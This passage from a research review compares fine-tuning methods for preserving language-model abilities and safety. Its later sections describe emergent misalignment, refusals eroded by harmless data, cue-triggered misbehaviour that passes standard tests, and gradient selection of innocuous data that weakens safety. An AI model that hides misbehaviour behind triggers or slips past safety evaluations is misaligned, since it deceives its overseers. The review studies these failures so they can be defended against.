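The simplest constraint is a lower learning rate, which changes only the size of the training steps. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked reasoning. With a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on MedCalc and 38.1% on general tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. With a rate of 0.000001, their MedCalc average was 2.4 points lower, at 53.4%, but their general average was 31 points higher, at 69.2%.

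Lin and colleagues also tried giving less weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability. At the higher learning rate, this raised the general score to 50.2% and gave 54.2% on MedCalc. Ordinary training at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on the general measure and less than a point lower on MedCalc. Lin and colleagues suggest that many earlier reports of severe forgetting reflect large learning rates.

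Their theory bounds the rise in the old loss when the target loss improves by $\Delta$:

$$\text{rise in old loss} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2 s$$

where $s$ measures the size of each step's effect on the predictions, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first. The bound therefore allows some forgetting at any learning rate, much as the spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues sets a minimum that smaller steps cannot remove.

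Marek and colleagues observed such a limit with their six-million-parameter models. They trained each one on Spanish until it reached the same loss, so a low learning rate could not look safer merely because the model had learned less. Lower rates reduced forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns, until halving the rate only doubled the number of steps. With replay, the models could use a high rate, reach the same Spanish loss much sooner and still keep their English. This is a fair comparison between low learning rates and replay, though Llama-3.2-1B is about two hundred times the size of these models.

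A small learning rate isn't always the best choice. When Lin and colleagues trained models to classify shopping results by outputting only a label, without reasoning, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one on both measures. In some other cases, the lower rate led to noticeably worse target performance.

### Measured trade-offs

Retention and target gains can be compared on a chart with the target score on the horizontal axis and the score on other tasks on the vertical axis. The starting model is at the upper left, and a good method moves it to the right without lowering it. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two targets, MedCalc and iGSM's synthetic math problems. The general scores below are averages over six benchmarks.

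| Method | iGSM | General, after iGSM | MedCalc | General, after MedCalc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.4% | 57.1% | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00001 | 100% | 1.7% | 57.4% | 2.6% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 60.6% | 11.9% | 35.6% | 9.2% |
| SFT, learning rate 0.000001 | 93.0% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.8% |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53.3% | 56.3% | 51.1% |

Wang and colleagues summarize these results as a loss of "over 53%" for standard SFT and "under 5%" for Anchored Learning, measured in percentage points on the general average. Standard SFT lowered that average by about 55 points, more than 95% of its original value. Anchored Learning lowered it by 3.8 points after training on iGSM but 6.0 after training on MedCalc, so "under 5%" is correct only for iGSM.

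On the chart, standard SFT is in the lower right corner, while Anchored Learning and the low learning rate are both near the upper right. Lowering the learning rate alone recovered about 48 of the 55 points lost after fine-tuning on iGSM. Anchored Learning recovered roughly 4 more but used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as standard SFT. Most of those 4 points came from one arithmetic puzzle, Countdown, on which the low-rate model fell to 0.4% and the anchored model kept 18.4%. The two models scored about the same on programming, which makes up four of the six benchmarks.

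Anchored Learning looked better with Llama-3.2-3B. It scored 99.4% on iGSM, compared with 64.8% for the low learning rate, and its general score was slightly higher. When the researchers trained Qwen on iGSM, MedCalc and instruction following in turn, the two methods finished with almost the same general score, 51.8% and 52.3%. But the anchored model still scored 70.0% on iGSM, while the model trained with the low learning rate had dropped to 33.0%.

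On both targets, the KL penalty led to less retention and smaller target gains than the low learning rate. This is weak evidence against such penalties in general, because Wang and colleagues tested only one strength ($\lambda = 0.2$) and reversed the order of the two models in the divergence, so their penalty does not produce a blended target.

PSFT's position on the chart differs between studies. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on mathematics rose from 38.0% to 47.0% with PSFT and 48.0% with SFT. On seven tests outside mathematics, it averaged 61.3% with PSFT and 57.9% with SFT, compared with 59.9% before fine-tuning. Without IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the gap between the methods is less than one percentage point. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 54.4% with SFT and to 73.0% with PSFT.

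PSFT had a larger benefit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 59.3% outside mathematics with PSFT and 50.5% with SFT. Excluding IFEval cuts that gap by about half. When Zhu and colleagues ran a short phase of ordinary SFT before PSFT, mathematics scores improved, but IFEval scores fell about as far as with SFT alone on both models.

Li and colleagues got a less favourable result for PSFT when they trained two 4-billion-parameter models on recordings of agents fixing software. The target was 89 software problems, and the other tests covered science questions, tool use and programming. A problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The table shows the unweighted average of the three other tests.

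| Method | Qwen3.5-4B, target | Qwen3.5-4B, other tests | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.7% | 60.6% | 20.2% | 64.6% |
| SFT | 66.3% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 52.2% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 64.0% | 51.6% | 18.0% | 60.4% |
| PSFT | 59.6% | 60.1% | 13.5% | 63.5% |
| PG-SFT | 66.3% | 60.7% | 30.3% | 64.0% |

Here PSFT stayed at about the same height as the starting model but moved slightly to the left. It may have needed more training, since its predictions had barely changed. Zhu and colleagues used results after 1,300 steps for PSFT and 700 for SFT with their Qwen model.

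PG-SFT raised the target score with almost no drop on the other tests. To find out whether the varying weights mattered, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with every token weighted at 0.35, PG-SFT's average weight. The model drifted from its starting point by a similar amount. Its target score fell to 56.2%, below where it began, but its average on the other tests was 62.6%, higher than with PG-SFT. The varying weights therefore seem to have helped the model learn the target more than they helped it retain other abilities.

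This control is itself a KL penalty by the blending formula, with $\lambda$ of about 1.9. It drifted much less than the model in the table's KL row and retained much more. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty does not reliably preserve abilities, but judging by their own control, the outcome seems to depend heavily on the penalty's strength. They also measured drift only on agent recordings, not on science questions. On the target, PG-SFT and SFT each solved 59 of the 89 problems and the starting model solved 54, a small gap that another training run could change considerably.

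Jing and colleagues report that training Qwen3-8B with SoFT on a mixture of agent tasks raised its geometric mean score from 24.0 to 28.1 on tests close to the training data and from 37.8 to 48.5 on a second group of other tests. Ordinary SFT raised the first score to 27.2 but lowered the second to 36.7. SoFT's predictions drifted about a tenth as far as SFT's. However, the second group covered the same four areas as the training data, including customer service and programming, so it tested whether skills transferred to new benchmarks more than whether the model kept unrelated abilities. Jing and colleagues chose SoFT's strength for each area using separate validation data, and did not include a uniform blend among the main alternatives.

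### The missing comparison with subset updates

None of these studies tests subset updates. Hu and colleagues compare their methods with standard training and data selection, and Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out replay, so it is unclear whether choosing general gradients at every step retains more than mixing the same examples into training or lowering the learning rate.

A fair test could use the existing SAMSum setup, with 16 dialogues as the target and Alpaca as the general data. One model would train with the Layer-Wise Subset Update. Another would train on ordinary batches of eight Alpaca examples and one dialogue, with a tuned weight on the dialogue. This second method would resemble replay and use the same data as the first, although Alpaca is a poor record of what the model could do before fine-tuning. A third model would replay text written by the starting model, and a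 fourth would train on the dialogues alone at a range of low learning rates.

Each method would need the same number of tuning runs and the same total computing time, including the time to generate replay text. Matching the number of steps would not be enough, because some steps take longer to compute and low learning rates need more of them. The researchers would then compare the models at the same summary score on unseen dialogues. Otherwise, a method could appear to retain more because it had learned less. They would also have to test abilities that neither SAMSum nor Alpaca exercises much, and count the questions that each model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after.

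Subset updates might overfit less than replay at the same summary score, because they exclude most of the noise in the target gradient and replay includes all of it. Replay might retain more, because it keeps every old example in the loss, while a subset update can drop examples that conflict with the target.

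## Narrow targets that change broad behaviour

Most of the retention tests described so far measure knowledge, mathematics or programming. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and avoid giving harmful advice. Fine-tuning can undo this training without lowering any capability score, so a model may start helping with crimes and still answer physics questions as well as before.

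Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that training on grade-school mathematics problems weakened a model's guardrails. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of such problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples did more damage. The paper also introduces a method that limits changes to the internal structure behind refusals. This method preserved safety much better than ordinary training, and the models still reached competitive scores on the problems.

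### Safety losses from harmless data

A safety test in one language can miss losses in another. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to flag bad answers. The share of flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean but by less than a percentage point in English, too little to distinguish from chance. The Korean rate rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean. Random weight changes of the same size as those from fine-tuning had no detectable effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the increase.

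The classifier overestimated the rise in unsafe answers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which were which. Each found a rise of 6 to 10 points, compared with the classifier's 14. One of the researchers did the same and found no statistically significant rise. The classifier also flagged Korean answers to harmless questions 5.5 points more often after fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

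This first round of fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse at following instructions, which might suggest that the training had gone badly. The researchers therefore trained the model on a task it did learn, summarizing news articles in one sentence. Its summaries improved by 8 points on ROUGE-L, but the flagged share of its Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points, which a developer who tested only the summaries would have missed.

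Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs on the first model, both using 47 of its own earlier refusals. One was SafeGrad, which, like A-GEM, adjusts the training gradient when it conflicts with the gradient on the refusals. It reduced the Korean rise from 12.7 points to 4.4. The other was to mix five copies of the refusals into the training data. This reduced the rise further, even though both methods used the refusals about equally often. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so part of its advantage may come from a general increase in refusals.

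### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow targets do more than weaken refusals. In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code whenever a user asked for help with Python. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in other ways that were not in its training examples.

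Forgetting explains only part of this. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either good or subtly harmful legal advice and asked it unrelated questions. After training on the good advice, 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% after the harmful advice. If the model had merely forgotten its safety training while learning about law, the two results should have been much closer.

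Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). According to Kaczér and colleagues, the paper found that a model needs a smaller change in its parameters to become bad in general than to become bad on one subject only, and that the general solution is also more stable. If so, limiting the distance from the starting weights could make matters worse by favouring the broad change over the narrow one.

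*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often prevented it. When the narrow data were medical, stopping early prevented broader untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

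Other changes to the training schedule have been less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set. They found no strong run with better broad behaviour at the same or a lower training loss. This is consistent with the results on early stopping, because stopping early usually leaves the training loss somewhat higher.

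### A KL penalty against mixed-in general data

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. Their work was meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model, so they wanted methods that let the model learn the customer's narrow task, even an undesirable one, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

They used four narrow data sets of 5,400 training examples each. One contained insecure code, and the other three contained subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. After training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of these data sets with LoRA, they tested it on new questions from the same subject and on eight general questions in three formats each. Another language model scored every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

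One of their constraints was a KL penalty with strength $\lambda = 0.1$, which discouraged the model from departing from its original predictions on the narrow examples. Another was to add 5% of general data, drawn at random from a collection of harmless instructions with good answers. They also tried selecting general data whose answers had much lower probability under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, leaving out refusals. The table shows unweighted averages over the four narrow data sets.

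| Training | Misaligned answers, narrow subject | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| No constraint | 35.7% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 19.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% general data, random | 35.5% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| 5% general data, selected | 36.3% | 1.0% | 13.4% |

Both constraints prevented most of the broad misalignment. The KL penalty cut learning of the narrow behaviour almost in half, while the general data left it intact. But the models trained with general data still gave many incoherent answers. Those answers could not count as misaligned, so these models may behave worse than their misalignment rates suggest. Each result comes from a single training run.

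A weaker penalty removed the disadvantage on one of the four data sets. With insecure code and $\lambda = 0.03$, the model wrote bad code about as often as without a constraint (50.2% against 51.6%), and only 0.5% of its general answers were misaligned. Mixing in random general data gave a similar result but made 14.6% of general answers incoherent, compared with 0.6% for the penalty. With legal advice, no penalty strength worked as well as mixing in random general data, which gave misaligned answers to 2.3% of general questions and 21.2% of narrow ones. At $\lambda = 0.03$, 18.4% of general answers were still misaligned. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 cut this to 3.0% but also cut the narrow rate from 22.7% to 9.2%.

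Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model, needed more general data. Without a constraint, 30.3% of its general answers were misaligned on average. Adding 5% of selected data reduced this to 4.5%, and 50% reduced it to 0.3%. Training on the original model's own answers to the random general prompts, instead of the answers in the collection, reduced the share of incoherent general answers from 7.4% to 1.8%. Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment showed a similar problem with text from another model.

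### What each method holds in place

The difference between the two methods probably comes from the prompts they cover. In these experiments, the KL penalty applied to the same answers that the training was trying to change, so it worked directly against the narrow target. It protected the model's other behaviour only indirectly, by making the model change less. Training on the general data penalised bad behaviour on ordinary requests without opposing the narrow target, so a change confined to the narrow subject fitted the combined data better than a broad one.

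The same difference appeared when Kaczér and colleagues trained models on three harmless tasks. In one, the plus and times signs swapped meanings, so the model had to give answers its earlier training had taught it were wrong. In another, the model answered questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The last used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics.

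| Harmless task | Starting model | No constraint | KL penalty | 5% general data, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with swapped signs | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% | 91.3% |

The penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped signs at all but did not hurt its performance on Faroese. This may be because the starting model was confident of the old answers in arithmetic, whereas in Faroese it lacked the right answers but was not confident of any wrong ones.

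Even so, complete failure is surprising at $\lambda = 0.1$. By the blending formula for KL penalties, that strength leaves 91% of the weight on the demonstrated token, which should have let the model learn at least some of the new arithmetic. But the formula puts the starting model first in the divergence, while Kaczér and colleagues put the trained model first. In that order, the penalty for adopting a new answer grows as the answer's probability under the starting model falls, which may have made the swapped signs much harder to learn.

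A KL penalty can leave out the narrow examples, as the one used by Marek and colleagues did. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a penalty that applies only to safety-related tokens, which leaves the other tokens free to change. The comparison by Kaczér and colleagues therefore shows the drawbacks of applying a penalty to the narrow data, but not whether a penalty on general prompts would work better or worse than training on good answers to the same prompts.

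The protection may also disappear once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

### Bad behaviour that appears only on cue

Mixing in general data can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers to standard general questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the same questions included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

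The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Another experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that included fish all contained a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

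This model also scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse on it, but here even this honesty benchmark did not reveal the problem. Training on harmless conversations afterwards, instead of mixing them in, did not solve it either. After 10,000 such examples, models first trained on insecure code could still pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task.

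These results fit the idea that general data preserve good behaviour only in contexts like their own. A model can fit the mixture by behaving well in ordinary conversation and badly when a prompt resembles the bad examples. The low misalignment rates that Kaczér and colleagues measured with mixed-in data may therefore not hold for prompts closer to the narrow subject. Mixing still helped, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 misbehaved less often on prompts resembling the bad examples when the mixture contained less insecure code.

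### Why alignment scores can favour a harmful target

None of these studies tests subset updates, and the main experiments of Hu and colleagues do not measure emergent misalignment or whether models keep refusing harmful requests. Hu and colleagues did run one safety experiment, using reinforcement learning to make GPT-Neo-2.7B write less toxic text. When the target was the expected reward, the Global and Layer-Wise Subset Updates reduced toxicity to about a tenth of its level after standard training. Because the model was trained specifically to be less toxic, the experiment shows that subset updates can help a model learn safer behaviour, but it does not test whether the model would keep that behaviour while learning something else.

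Subset updates might limit emergent misalignment. If the target were insecure code and the general data were harmless instructions, the model could move only along averages of the harmless examples' gradients, so it might learn less of the bad behaviour.

The alignment scores themselves don't provide such protection, because they don't depend on whether the target is good or bad. If the target is insecure code, an example scores highly when training on it makes insecure code more likely.

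In the two-parameter example with four general gradients, suppose that example 1, with gradient (4, 0), teaches the model to refuse a dangerous request. The target gradient is (−3, 1.5). Example 1 conflicts with it and has a score of −12, the lowest of the four, so top-k selection drops it. The best pair gives the update (−1, 0.5), which raises the loss on the refusal by $4\eta_t$. The Full-Training Update would have lowered that loss by the same amount. A harmless target could also cause this loss to rise if learning it conflicted with refusing.

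Scores of this kind can even help find examples that weaken a model's safety without containing anything explicitly harmful. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) looks for such examples among ordinary instructions and answers. One of its two methods compares their gradients with those of a few harmful examples. A subset update with a harmful target would make a similar comparison at every step and then train on the best matches.

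A developer could guard against this by keeping a set of refusals separate from the general data and either training on them at every step or rejecting updates that raise the model's loss on them. Either way, the refusals would constrain training regardless of the target, but the model might still misbehave in situations they don't cover.
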